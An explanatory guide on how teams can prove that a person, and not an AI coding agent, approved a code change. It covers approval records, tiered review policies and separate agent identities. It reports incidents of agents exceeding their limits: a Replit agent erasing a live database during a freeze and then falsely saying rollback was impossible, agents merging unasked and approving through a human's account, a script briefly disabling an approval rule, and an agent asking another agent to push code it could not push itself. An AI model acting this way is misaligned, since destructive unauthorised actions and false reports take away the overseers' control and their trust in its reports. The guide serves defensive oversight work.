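# Proving that a person approved an AI agent's code change

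## What a record of approval has to prove

A coding agent is an AI system that edits code and runs commands, and many agents can also open, review and merge changes to software. Teams that use them often require a person with authority to approve a change before it reaches customers. Code review and change control relied on this step long before agents existed, and a team could usually assume that an approval from a colleague's account was the colleague's own decision. A team cannot assume this when an agent works through the colleague's account or can change the settings of the system that stores approvals, so it needs another way to prove that a person approved the change.

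The question is pressing because agents now write most of the new code at some large developers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, by the company's deputy chief information security officer, Clinton, reports that an internal agent merges more than half of all its code, while engineers keep final approval. Google's chief executive said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). Human developers then review that code, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. These are the companies' own counts, and Thubron,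 in *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written by AI*, cautions that such figures are not always comparable, since some cover new code and others shipped code. The volume of code matters as much as the share written by AI. Anthropic says its merges per day grew more than tenfold, and it describes human code review as a new bottleneck. Reviewers under that load have good reason to delegate, and an ordinary approval record does not show whether they did.

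### From the agent's branch to production

In an invented example, an online shop lets its support staff refund up to $50 without asking a manager, and someone asks a coding agent to raise the limit to $200. The shop keeps its code in a repository on a code host, a platform such as GitHub or GitLab that stores code and runs reviews. Production, the live system, runs from a branch called main. The agent creates its own branch, edits the limit and saves the result as a commit, a snapshot of the code that also points to the previous snapshot. The commit's name is a cryptographic hash of its content and history, so changing a single character produces a commit with a different name. We'll call the agent's commit c1.

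The agent pushes c1 to the code host and opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to a branch with its discussion, reviews and test results (GitLab calls it a merge request). The latest revision in a pull request is its head commit, at this point c1. Opening the pull request also starts continuous integration (CI), the service that runs tests and other jobs automatically on each change. Teams commonly keep the instructions for those jobs in the same repository, where an agent may be able to edit them. Some jobs need a key or token, for instance to install new code on the live servers. The CI service stores it as a CI secret and releases it only to certain jobs.

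The tests pass, and Dana, who looks after the payments code, reads the change and approves it. An approval is a recorded statement by an authorised account that a given revision may enter the branch. Because main is a protected branch, the code host allows changes to it only when set conditions are met. Here, the conditions are one approval from somebody other than the author and a successful run of the tests, which makes the tests a required check. Normally, the host would now merge c1, and a CI job would collect its key and deploy the new limit to production.

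But before the merge, the agent pushes another commit, c2, which might fix a typo in a comment or add a zero to the limit. Dana has not seen it. Can anyone tell, just before the merge or a year later, that she approved c1 and never looked at c2?

### Five facts

A useful record shows who made the decision, on which revision, for which branch, when, and under which rule. For the refund change, it might show that Dana approved revision c1 for the main branch on Tuesday at 14:05, under a rule requiring one approval from a payments code owner other than the author. A code owner is a person or team that a file in the repository names as a required reviewer for certain paths. Anyone can see from this record that revision c2 has no approval.

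The person is the hardest of the five to establish. Manji (2026) explains in *Who Approved This?*, a study of 786 merged pull requests at the London fintech startup Bashi AI, that GitHub's approval record consists of an account, a revision, a state and a time. From 3 October 2026, every merge into the startup's main branch, except those from dependency bots, had an approval from an account other than the author's. For 71 of those 263 merges, the only valid approval was one that an agent had submitted through the technical lead's account. Manji is that technical lead, and he cannot say which of the decisions were his own because he kept no note of them. The study covers one company with three engineers, so the proportion may differ elsewhere, but wherever agents share people's accounts, the record will not show whether the person made the decision.

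Even a record that identifies Dana proves only that she decided. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, a guide from an organisation that publishes software security advice, treats approval as a sign that the developer has reviewed and understood the change. One of the two engineers Manji surveyed described a looser practice, in which review agents read the diff (the list of changed lines), run the tests and draft the review, and the engineer checks their findings and decides. That engineer usually reads "a good part of the diff, but not every line". A team can accept either practice, but it should write down which one an approval stands for, because nobody can tell from the record afterwards.

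The revision matters because people approve what they have looked at. UT Austin's lecture slides on agent authorisation, *Authorization you build*, treat an instruction such as "approve deployment" as insufficient and tie each approval to one exact effect on one exact state. Their sample approval contains a hash of the intended action, the approver's identity, a fifteen-minute expiry time and a single-use number. In a pull request, the commit hash can be the main part of such a record because it identifies the exact code. The problem with c2 also occurs in practice. Over less than three weeks at Bashi AI, GitHub dismissed 106 approvals because a later commit had changed the head, affecting a quarter of the pull requests.

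The record should also name the destination branch, because the same commit can be harmless on a working branch and live on main. On 14 October an agent at the startup merged seven pull requests into working branches in 58 seconds, six of them on approvals that named earlier commits. The merges didn't break the startup's policy, which covered only main and the production branch, but an auditor who counted those approvals without checking the destination would misread them. The branch also limits what a person has approved. Dana's agreement to put c1 on main does not cover a separate release branch.

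A record of approval needs times to show whether the approval came before the merge. During five days when the startup was still moving to its new rule, 18 merges lacked an approval or a passing check beforehand. Fourteen received an approval later, and without times they would look like ordinary approved changes. The other four never received one.

The approval rule (the condition on approvals that a code change must meet) can itself be altered. On 29 September, a script at the same startup set the required number of approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the old number ten seconds later. GitHub's branch-protection settings show only their current state, so somebody who checked them that afternoon would have found the requirement in place. The record therefore has to preserve the rule as it stood at the moment of the merge, along with any exemption. Exemptions can be legitimate.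 Manji expects an auditor to treat late approval under a recorded emergency procedure differently from no approval.

### The agent's own report

The agent should not keep this record, even though it is present at every step, because its reports can be false. In July 2025 an agent on Replit, a platform for building software with AI, erased a live database belonging to the business SaaStr, despite repeated instructions to freeze the code. It then reported that rollback was impossible, but a restore worked. UT Austin uses the case to argue that "the agent's own report is not evidence" and that a system should check each reported effect against what actually happened.

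Reports can also mislead because of an omission or a bug. A Bashi AI agent told to do research and take no action merged two pull requests, and the team learned of it from a routine query rather than from the agent's report. Another time, a merge script read a summary status instead of the required check and logged four merges as having passed their tests. Three had failed, and the fourth was merged before any test run had started.

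None of this requires an agent that intends to deceive. An agent can write "Dana approved c2" just as easily whether or not it is true, so the sentence is weak evidence that she approved it. The same goes for a comment on the pull request, a line in a commit message or an entry in any log the agent can edit. Manji concludes that a record of a decision is useful evidence only if it arrives through a channel the agent cannot use, such as an approval from an identity that no agent holds. Transcripts of agent sessions are still worth keeping. Manji matched the commands in them to events on GitHub and learned which approvals an agent had submitted, but not who had decided on them.

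### Blocking a merge and proving an approval

Preventing an unapproved merge and recording an approval are separate jobs, and a team can do one without the other. In about the first ten weeks, 264 of the startup's 391 merges went ahead without prior approval from a second account. Nothing blocked them, but GitHub's records clearly show that the approvals were missing. From October the rule did block unapproved merges into main, but the records for those merges cannot establish whether a person made the decision. In the refund case, prevention means that the code host blocks the merge of c2 until Dana looks again. With only a record, an auditor could discover the mismatch later, possibly after the shop had paid out the larger refunds.

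Records also differ in how well they withstand tampering. A tamper-resistant record is hard for the agent to alter. The approvals that a code host stores in its own database are tamper-resistant if the agent's account has no power to change them. A tamper-evident record can be altered, but the alteration shows. Commit hashes work this way, because any edit to c1 would produce a different hash. So do attestations, which are signed, machine-readable statements about a revision, such as who approved it. The supply-chain security standard SLSA builds on them. A signature exposes edits to the statement it covers, but not the deletion of the whole statement. An agent that obtained the signing key could also forge an approval that would pass verification, so tamper-evidence depends on keeping at least the key tamper-resistant.

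A team can keep the approval rule or the proof of approval in any of three places. With repository settings, the code host stores approvals and refuses any merge that lacks them. With a CI secret, a trusted CI job confirms the approval, then signs or publishes the result with a key that the agent cannot reach. An external review system, separate from the code host's own approval feature, records approvals or decides whether a change may merge.

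### Five situations

In each of these arrangements, the record means what it appears to mean only if certain trust assumptions hold. The most important assumption is about what the agent can access. Five situations put different things at risk, and more than one can apply at once.

| Situation | What is within reach | What could happen to the refund change |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can push only to its own branch | The code in its pull request | The agent replaces c1 with c2 after Dana's approval, but cannot touch the approval or the rule |
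| The agent can edit CI definitions | The jobs that run and what they test | c2 passes a check that no longer tests the limit, or a changed job exposes a CI secret if the service releases it to that job |
| The agent holds a person's credentials | Whatever that person's account may do | An approval of c2 appears under Dana's name, identical in form to a real one |
| The agent has administrator rights | The approval rule itself | The agent suspends the rule, merges c2 and restores the rule |
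| The code host or review service is itself compromised | Stored approvals, settings and verdicts | The service shows an approval that Dana never gave, and its own logs may agree |

By default, teams start from a more serious case than the mildest of these. OWASP says many developers let agents run with the developer's full permissions and accept their actions automatically, and that these agents can modify CI configuration. At Bashi AI, the agents had both a person's credentials and administrator rights, because they used a login that could approve and merge changes and administer branch protection. Every change to the protection settings that Manji found in the transcripts came from an agent session.

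An agent can also have more influence than its own permissions show. Clinton describes an incident-response agent at Anthropic that could write documents, post in company channels and read production logs, but could not deploy a fix. After a model upgrade, it sent an unprompted Slack message asking another Claude instance, which could write code, to push the fix. A human review gate caught the attempt. The first agent's own permissions did not let it change any code, so a team deciding which of the five situations it faces has to consider what its agents can get other agents to do.

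## Deciding which changes need a person's approval

A team can require a person's approval for every change, require it only for changes to high-risk parts of the code, or let changes merge without approval and have people read a sample afterwards. The team has to choose before deciding where to keep approval records, because an auditor can call an approval missing only if a written rule required one.

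### Every change, risky paths or a sample

Requiring approval for every change is the simplest rule to audit, because any merge without an approval breaks it and nobody has to argue over whether a refund limit counts as risky. However, it takes up more of people's attention. In August 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged more than 3,000 changes during a two-week sprint to speed up claude.ai and its desktop app, according to Help Net Security's *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* (2026). Claude wrote the fixes and people approved every change. The team says that none of the changes caused a customer-facing incident or a rollback, so the rule can work at more than 200 changes a day, at least for a short push with a clear goal. But the number of approvals doesn't show how closely anybody read the code.

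A team can require approval only for changes to certain paths (file locations in the repository), such as everything in a folder called payments. This saves reviewers' attention for the code where an error would do the most harm. However, the team has to predict where harmful changes will occur, and if it is wrong, one can merge without anyone seeing it.

Sampling means that people read a portion of the changes after they merge. It cannot stop a bad change from merging, so it suits only changes that the team can easily undo. The online shop can correct a misleading help page in minutes, but restoring the old refund limit does not bring back money it has already paid out.

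A team can estimate how often unapproved changes go wrong by checking a random sample, but a small sample can easily miss bad changes. If the team reads a random 5% of its changes, it has a 5% chance of catching any particular bad one. If there are 20 bad changes, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Even if 1% of all changes were bad, a random sample of 300 would contain none of them about 5% of the time.

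After the merge, a system that the agents cannot influence should pick changes at random for a person to read. The team should record who read each one and what they found. This later reading is not an approval, and the team should not record it as one. The record should show that no person approved the other changes.

### Writing a tiered policy

A tiered policy combines these options by sorting changes according to the harm they could do. The shop's policy might look like this:

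| Change | Tier | Whose approval it needs before merging | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication: login, sessions, permissions | High | A security code owner | One error can expose every customer's account |
| Payments, including the refund limit | High | A payments code owner | Undoing the change does not recover the money |
| CI definitions, the code owners file and this policy | High | A platform code owner | One edit can switch off the checks on everything else |
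| Edits to existing tests | Same as the code they test | Same as the code they test | A weaker test can let a later fault through |
| New tests | Low | Nobody's; people read 10% after merging | They add a check and remove none |
| Documentation for customers and staff | Low | Nobody's; people read 2% after merging | Errors are usually cheap to correct |
| Everything else | Medium | Any engineer other than the one who gave the agent the task | A path that nobody thought to list still gets a person |

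A pull request that touches several areas should take the highest tier assigned to any of them. Otherwise, a one-line payments change could merge without approval as part of a large documentation update. The agent's own description of its change should not decide the tier either.

Changes to tests need more care than changes to documentation, though the two are usually placed in the same low tier. An agent that raises the refund limit from $50 to $200 may have a good reason to edit the test that expects $50, but the payments owner should see both edits, because the required check is only as strict as the tests it runs. New tests are also programs that the CI service runs, so they belong in the low tier only if the jobs that run them receive no CI secrets.

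Some files that look like documentation are instructions to agents. Clinton explains that Anthropic's security team puts its coding guidelines in CLAUDE.md files, which Claude follows as it writes code. A careless edit to one could affect every later change, so the shop should put these files in the same tier as its CI definitions.

Path rules fail when the code that controls risky behaviour is in an unexpected file. A rule for the payments folder will miss a change to the refund limit if that limit is one line in a general settings file. The shop could move the limit into a file that the payments team owns. It could also use a classifier, here an AI model that reads each change and assigns a risk level. If the classifier can raise the tier but never lower it, its mistakes cannot remove an approval that the path rule requires.

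People read 2% of documentation changes and 10% of new tests, so each fault they find in the documentation represents about 50 in the whole set, and each faulty test represents about ten. If the shop added up the raw counts, the documentation would look better than it is.

### Anthropic's practice in 2026

Anthropic has described such a policy in some detail, though all the figures are its own. In the company's August 2026 account, Clinton says that it sorts its code by risk and decides how much to automate for each tier. Some entire codebases require strict human approval. Elsewhere, agents can review and approve changes. The company logs every approval with the signals and reasoning behind it, and people review a sample weighted toward riskier changes. The logged reasoning is still the agent's own account, but the log gives reviewers a list of automated decisions to sample from.

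Clinton reports that the share of pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. He also says that the automated process would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, an estimate that The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes as a retrospective analysis.

New reviewing agents at Anthropic start in what Clinton calls shadow mode, where they post comments for a person to approve until they have earned trust. The security team also tests them by trying to insert malicious changes. A smaller team could use shadow mode before moving any kind of change to a lower tier. For a few weeks, an agent and a person would judge the same changes separately, and only the person's decision would count. The team would then review every change the agent approved and the person rejected.

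On 13 October Anthropic published *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, about replacing Git with its own version control system. A Japanese summary, @IT's *1年以内に他社も「もうGitは限界」 1日3万マージに激増のAnthropicが明かす「AIエージェント規模」開発インフラ構築の裏側*, reports that merges rose from about 2,500 a day in May to more than 30,000 in September. It adds that the engineers who built the new system now review the intent of each change instead of reading the code line by line. Mynavi News' *AIによるコード生成急増でGitが限界に？* (2026) says only that they spend more time on intent than on reading code. Both descriptions concern a team of seven, so they don't establish a rule for the whole company. Anthropic's review tool can distinguish a change that affects only comments from one that affects sensitive logic.

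A post from the team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is more specific about approvals. It appeared two days later, and @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術* summarises it. A classifier assigns each change to one of three tiers:

- Low-risk changes, such as documentation, wording and features for internal use, need no human approval once they pass the automated reviews and security checks.
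- Medium-risk changes need one person. They include ordinary product changes and sensitive areas such as the automatic updater.
- High-risk changes need two people.

A second classifier can require a person's approval even when the change's tier does not, and changes to some paths always require it. An unresolved finding from a reviewing agent blocks the merge at every tier.

The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, and that person may be the author. This is a weaker standard than the shop's, which requires someone other than the author. Clinton's statement that engineers own final approval therefore cannot mean that a person approves each change. In March 2026 Anthropic said its new Code Review tool "won't approve PRs — that's still a human call", according to ETV Bharat's *Claude Review* (2026). Seven months later, the company's own low-risk changes to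 Claude Code no longer needed a person's approval.

Between June and September, the number of pull requests merged into Claude Code more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert, or undo, fell by over 40%. The tiers may deserve only part of the credit, because the team also relied on reviews before the pull request opened, staged releases and quick ways to switch features off. The revert rate also leaves out faults that nobody noticed. By contrast, incidents at the software company Honeycomb grew roughly in proportion to merges, which rose from about 30 to 74 on peak weekdays, according to Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day*.

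### How people review agents' changes

Many changes from agents appear to merge without recorded review. In *Collaborator or Assistant?*, Chung and Hassan (2026) reconstructed the histories of 29,585 GitHub pull requests involving five coding tools. For each, they identified who made the first commit, whether a review took place and which account merged the change. About 90% of pull requests from GitHub's Copilot went to review, as did just over half of those from Devin and Cursor. With OpenAI's tools, 76.5% reached a result with no recorded review stage.

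The tools may not explain the whole difference. Chung and Hassan also looked at 34 repositories that used both kinds of tool. In those repositories, a person's account merged 59.6% of the changes made with OpenAI's tools and Claude Code, compared with 49.7% of those made with the other three, which suggests that each repository's own rules matter. Most of the data comes from April to September 2025, so it describes an early stage.

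Chung and Hassan conclude that people keep almost all the authority to merge. Automated accounts made only 54 merges, and 33 of those followed a human review. For the other 21, the logs are not enough to tell whether a person had set up automatic merging or an agent had acted alone. However, the conclusion depends on how they classified accounts. They counted an account as human unless GitHub labelled it a bot or its name contained a word such as "copilot" or "claude". An agent that merged through an engineer's login, as agents did at Bashi AI, would therefore count as a person. Chung and Hassan add that a thirty-second approval and a thorough review look identical in the logs.

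According to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), Duma and colleagues also found that many AI-generated pull requests receive no review. When there was a review, automated agents did a substantial part of it, and people often steered the agent instead of inspecting the code independently. A human comment on a pull request is therefore poor evidence that a person examined the change.

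Reviewers' standards sound much stricter when researchers ask about them. For *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, asking each of them matching questions about pull requests by people and by AI. If a change was probably fine but they could not fully verify it in time, 19.4% said they would block it until someone resolved the doubt when the author was a person, and 43.9% said they would when the author was an AI. For pull requests by people, 41.0% usually approved because of test coverage and 28.5% because of their own reasoning through the critical cases. For those by AI, 23.8% relied on test coverage and 55.2% on their own reasoning.

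These answers are self-reported, and the logs come from other projects and mostly from an earlier period, so the two do not directly contradict each other. But a team should not assume that its reviewers will keep to their stated standards when the queue is long. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of developers who use coding agents, in which 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code. The survey ran in August and September 2026 and recruited through social media, referrals and a paid research platform; 203 of 583 submissions remained after screening. Half of the respondents required extra human review for high-risk changes. Only 20% logged or audited what their agents did, so most would have little to consult if they later had to reconstruct an agent's actions.

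A policy about code paths cannot cover everything an agent does, because agents often ask permission to run a command or change a production setting, and the effects may never appear in a pull request. In the same survey, 61% of the respondents who read most or all of their agents' code with care still often approved at least one kind of action with little scrutiny. The figure for other developers was 67%, not a statistically significant difference. At the shop, Dana could read every line of c1 and still let the agent run a command that changes the approval rule. The policy therefore has to cover changes to repository settings separately, and a person should make those changes from an account that no agent can use.

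### Whether agents can replace human review

The software researcher Martin Monperrus argues that inspection by coding agents will supersede human code review, and Anthropic's experience offers reasons to take that view seriously. The Claude Code team considers it extremely difficult, if not impossible, for people to read every line at the present pace. Clinton points out that security bugs regularly ship despite human review. In an Anthropic example reported by ETV Bharat, the Code Review tool flagged a routine-looking one-line change that would have broken authentication, and the engineer admitted they would have missed it. Clinton also cites the software company Intercom, which automatically approves 19% of its pull requests. Its deployments doubled while downtime from faulty code changes fell by 35%.

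One reply is that approval also settles who will answer for a change. In the survey of 239 practitioners, 29.3% named unclear ownership as a reason to pause the review of an AI-authored change, compared with 14.6% for a human-authored one. One respondent explained that they could usually discuss the implementation with a human author. A reviewing agent may find more bugs than Dana does, but the shop cannot hold it responsible for the refunds. This argument requires a named person who knows enough about the change to accept or refuse it. Dana does not have to read every line, and agents can do much of the checking.

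Another reply is that the agents may all miss the same thing. Clinton says that Anthropic's reviewing agents, each with a narrow task, "do not share biases and blindspots", but he gives no measurement of this. Claude writes most of the company's code and also reviews it. Separate tasks and contexts may well produce different findings, but reviewers that run on the same model could still misread a requirement in the same way. If three reviewers each miss a certain kind of fault 20% of the time, all three will miss it in 0.8% of cases if their misses are independent, and in 20% if they always miss it together. A team can estimate how often their misses coincide by planting known faults and counting how many get past every reviewer.

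People also have blind spots. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which 385 developers judged proposed code revisions, and greater complexity made them more likely to accept incorrect ones. So we can't justify keeping human reviewers by assuming they are better at finding bugs. Agents with good tests probably don't need human approval for documentation and other changes that are easy to undo. The published evidence is too limited to justify removing human approval for changes to authentication, payments or CI definitions, where one shared mistake could cause serious harm and be hard to reverse.

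### What an approval stands for

As agents take over more of the reading, the same approval can stand for very different work. The policy should name one of three meanings for each tier:

- The person read every changed line and understood it.
- The person checked a reviewing agent's findings and the evidence for them, and may not have read the rest.
- The person knew the purpose of the change and its main risks, and accepted responsibility for merging it without vouching for the code.

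Suppose that c1 raises the refund limit as requested but also removes the check that stops a refund from exceeding the purchase price. If Dana's approval meant that she had read every line, the shop should ask how she missed the deletion. If it meant that she had validated an agent's findings, the shop should first ask why the agent didn't report the deletion. If it meant only that she accepted the risk, the shop should ask whether anyone had told her enough to judge it. If the shop hasn't written down what approval means, an auditor may assume that Dana read every line, even though nobody asked her to, and she may take the blame for the deletion.

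For its high tier, the shop could require a full reading and ask for smaller pull requests to make this practical. For its medium tier, it could accept validated findings. When a large automatic rewrite is too long for anyone to read, the honest course is to have a senior engineer accept the risk by name. The policy should also state whether an approval from a reviewing agent, such as GitHub's Copilot, can count towards the rule.

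The approver needs to see what the shop takes an approval to mean when deciding whether to give one. The shop could put one sentence in its pull request template: "By approving, I confirm that I have read every changed line." Dana should be able to record a weaker statement when the full one would be false. GitHub's approval record does not include the wording of the policy, so the shop must keep a dated copy of each version. An auditor can then look up what an approval meant on the day Dana gave it.

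## Giving agents and approvers separate identities

An approval has none of these meanings if an agent gave it through Dana's account. To prevent that, the shop has to give its agents their own accounts and no access to the credentials that people use to approve changes. For the riskiest changes, it can also ask for evidence that a person was present.

### Why the code host records an account

A code host identifies users by their credentials, such as a password, login cookie, SSH key or access token. It checks the permissions of the account that the credential belongs to and records the action under that account's name. When Dana clicks the approve button, her browser sends a cookie. An agent on her laptop can approve the same pull request by running a command, which sends a token that Dana created when she set up the tool. Both credentials belong to her account, so the host records an ordinary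 approval by Dana either way. Charlie Labs, which makes a coding agent, warns its customers that GitHub cannot tell the two apart.

At Bashi AI no agent had its own GitHub account, so the records left it as unclear who wrote a change as who approved it. Of the 786 merged pull requests that Manji studied, 428 came from his account with no label indicating an agent's involvement. He had session transcripts for 342 of these, and an agent had opened 330 of them. An auditor who relied on the labels would have attributed nearly all of them to Manji.

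### Setting up the accounts

The shop should start by giving each agent role, such as writing or reviewing code, its own account or app (an identity that the code host issues to a program). GitLab's developer guide *Composite Identity* warns that if several features share an account, the same user can appear to have both created and reviewed a merge request. A separate identity can also help an auditor trace how a change was made. For example, GitHub says that commits by its coding agent, Copilot cloud agent, name Copilot as the author and the person who requested the work as co-author, and link to the log of the agent's session. The agent has also signed its commits since April 2026, according to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026).

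*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends giving an agent an identity that is valid for minutes and a token that names the person, the task, the permitted actions and an expiry time. It argues against treating agents like traditional service accounts (accounts for programs), which often have long-lived credentials and permissions that nobody reviews. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that the agent should not be able to transfer its credentials, and that a team should check them again when the underlying model changes. For the refund task, the token could let the agent push to one branch and open one pull request.

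A short lifetime limits what a thief can do with a stolen token, but it does little to restrain an agent that holds the token legitimately, since the rapid merges at Bashi AI took less than a minute. Limiting the token's permissions, or keeping the token from the agent, is therefore more important. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a separate program that holds the credentials, checks that the agent has permission for an operation, and carries it out. GitHub restricts Copilot similarly. The agent cannot run Git commands directly, can push to only one branch, and cannot approve or merge a pull request.

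Only people should hold credentials that can give a required approval. Deleting Dana's token from the agent's configuration isn't enough if the agent runs under her user account on her laptop, where it may be able to read her other tokens or use her logged-in browser. Running agents on a different machine is safer. Clinton reports that Anthropic moved its coding to remote virtual machines and restricted where agents on them can send data. Such a move also protects approvals if engineers approve changes from their own laptops and never log in to the code host as themselves on the remote machine.

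The shop also has to check whose approvals count. Since September 2026, Copilot code review has been able to submit approvals that count towards the number GitHub requires. The option is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain file paths, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). Bots can be approvers on GitLab too, and *Merge Request Approval Rules for Manifest Projects*, from the US defence software platform Platform One, gives instructions for adding one. If a rule requires more approvals than it has assigned approvers, GitLab also counts approvals from other users with at least the Developer role, according to its *Merge request approval rules*. GitLab gives that role to its agents' service accounts, so their approvals might count. The shop should therefore assign enough people to each rule, list only people as code owners, and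 test whether an approval from an agent's account counts.

Neither agents nor the accounts that people use every day should have administrator rights. If Dana's everyday account can change the approval rule, so can an agent that gets hold of her login. Two or three people at the shop could each have a second account for changing settings and use it only on a machine where no agent runs. Agents and everyday accounts should also be unable to create tokens or exempt accounts from the rule. GitLab's *Service Account & Access Token Exceptions for Merge Request Approval Policies* describes a feature, new in version 18.2, that lets named service accounts bypass approval policies. Such exemptions can be useful for automatic version updates, but each one allows code into the protected branch without a person's approval.

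For the online shop, the result might look like this:

| Role | Push | Open pull requests | Review | Merge | Edit CI | Change settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | One branch per task | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Reviewing agent | No | No | Comments only | No | No | No |
| Merging agent | No | No | No | Once the change meets the rule | No | No |
| Engineer's everyday account | Own branches | Yes | Yes; approvals count on other people's changes | Once the change meets the rule | With a platform code owner's approval | No |
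| Administrator account | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Code hosts often combine several of these permissions in one role. If an organization cannot separate them, it has to use branch protection rules to block actions the account should not take.

### When one agent asks another

Agents can get around such a table by asking each other for help. Anthropic's incident-response agent, which looks for the cause of an alert, writes a report, and sometimes writes the code to fix the bug, asked another agent to push a fix before a human review gate caught the request.

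The agent was allowed to post messages, so it did not need to steal a token or exceed its permissions. Clinton concludes that a team should limit an agent's access and actions, including its access to other agents, rather than rely on the model's instructions or on beliefs about what the model can do. Anthropic did not ban such messages in response. Its agents now routinely communicate on Slack, and the company sends every message between agents to its security monitoring system. Clinton recommends that agents use the same channels as people.

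Security researchers call this kind of weakness a confused deputy, in which a program with more authority acts for one with less. Limits on what an agent can delegate don't prevent it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes that an agent should pass on only a subset of the authority it holds, but the incident-response agent passed on none and instead asked another agent to use the authority that other agent already had.

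The shop can test its table by treating all the agents that can contact each other as one agent with all their permissions. That combined agent could write c2, open the pull request, post a favourable review and ask for the merge, but it could not supply Dana's approval or change the rule that requires it. If the shop let the reviewing agent's approval count for payments code, the combined agent could put c2 into production without a person approving it.

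### Why the requester cannot be the approver

Giving an agent its own account can let the person who requested a change also approve it. Suppose Sam, an engineer at the shop, asked for the higher refund limit. If his agent opens the pull request through his login, the host treats Sam as the author and does not let him approve it. If the agent uses its own account, the agent becomes the author, and Sam could approve the change. The record would then show two accounts, although only one person took part.

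GitHub closes this gap for Copilot. A person who asks Copilot to create a pull request can still approve it, but GitHub does not count that approval towards the required number, so somebody else has to approve before the merge, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. When an automation starts Copilot on a schedule or after an event, GitHub attributes the pull request to the person who created the automation, and that person cannot approve it.

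Requiring a second person's approval is meant to stop one person from putting a change into production alone. If Sam misunderstood the refund policy, he would check the code against the same misunderstanding. He might also be dishonest, or a thief might have taken over his account. With a second approver, someone who did not write a mistaken request can catch the error, and a thief needs a second account.

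Sam did not write the code, so his review can count as a second person's check for coding mistakes. The Claude Code team's policy allows the one person involved in a change to be its author. But Sam's review does not protect against an error in his own request, or against fraud. The shop could accept his review alone for changes that are easy to undo, while a change to the refund limit needs Dana's approval.

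GitHub describes the rule only for Copilot. With another company's agent, or one that the shop built, the host may have no record of who requested the change. The shop could require two people to approve it, so that at least one of them is not the requester. A GitLab customer has asked for a similar rule, according to GitLab's *Require additional approvals for merge requests with AI-authored commits*.

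Two cases still need checking with Copilot. GitHub's wording covers the person who requested the pull request but does not mention a reviewer who later asks Copilot to change it. An auditor can look for such reviewers among the co-authors of Copilot's commits. The announcement of Copilot's approvals also describes no exception for pull requests that Copilot wrote, so a team that enables these approvals should make sure they cannot replace the second person's approval.

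### GitLab's treatment of agents

GitLab solves the same problem by naming the person as the author. Its agents use a composite identity, which GitLab's *Composite identity* defines as a single token that combines a service account with the person who started the agent. A request succeeds only if both have access. The agent gets the more restrictive of their two roles, so it has only the Developer role even when a Maintainer starts it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends such tokens because they name both the user and the agent, whereas an agent that impersonates a user leaves no record naming both.

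When the agent opens a merge request, GitLab lists the person as its author and, by default, prevents authors from approving their own work. The company reasons that, for compliance purposes, prompting an AI to write code counts as writing it yourself.

Git stores two names for each commit, the author who wrote the change and the committer who recorded it. When an agent pushes commits with Git, GitLab puts the service account in the author field and the person in the committer field. A team can then bar committers from approving the merge request, but GitLab's *Merge request approval settings* shows that this option is off by default. Even when it is on, if somebody else rebases the merge request (rewrites its commits on top of newer code), the committer's name changes, and the original committer may be able to approve. Since version 19.3, GitLab's audit events have recorded both the service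 account and the person it acted for.

Composite identity does not apply to scheduled automations, which run as a service account alone, with no person in the token. Under GitLab's developer guide, the service account is both author and committer when no person initiated the request, so those fields do not stop the engineer who set up the schedule from approving the result. GitHub's rule for Copilot automations does block that engineer's approval. Composite identity also does not apply to GitLab's agentic chat in the browser or code editor.

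Ordinary project access tokens can create the same gap. A maintainer can create one, use it to push code and open a merge request, and then approve the change from a personal account. *Merge requests*, an entry in GitLab's issue tracker, calls for extra safeguards because GitLab cannot determine whether the code's author controls the bot. Teams should also apply the two-person rule to merge requests opened with these tokens.

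### Showing that a person was present

Even with separate accounts, an agent might get access to Dana's login by accident or through a badly configured machine. The host can reduce this risk by asking her, when she approves a change, to do something the agent cannot do for her.

GitLab's paid plans can require approvers to log in again, with a password or through SAML, a standard that lets a company's own login service confirm users' identities. Regulated companies wanted this before coding agents were common. GitLab's *Require password authentication for merge request approval* records a request on behalf of medical companies, which had to rule out that someone else had approved a change at a computer that was already logged in. An agent that holds only Dana's cookie could not answer a password prompt, but one that finds her password in a file can enter it. With SAML, the strength of the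 evidence depends on what the login service requires. If it accepts Dana's existing session, she may not have to do anything, so the shop should test this before relying on it.

GitHub also asks users to log in again before some actions, which it calls sudo mode. GitHub's *Sudo mode* gives adding an SSH key and creating an access token as examples, but not approving a pull request. After logging in again, a user can take further sensitive actions for two hours without another login, and each such action restarts the two-hour period. Sudo mode may therefore stop an agent from creating a new token in Dana's name, but it does not show that she was present when her account approved c1.

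A passkey is a cryptographic key stored on a phone, on a computer or in a password manager, and usually unlocked with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. Unlike a password, it gives the agent no text to copy. GitHub accepts passkeys for sudo mode, and a company could require one in the login service behind GitLab's SAML prompt. Neither GitHub's nor GitLab's instructions describe a separate passkey prompt for approvals. Using a passkey shows that somebody unlocked the device, but that person may not have been Dana if she shares the device or its PIN.

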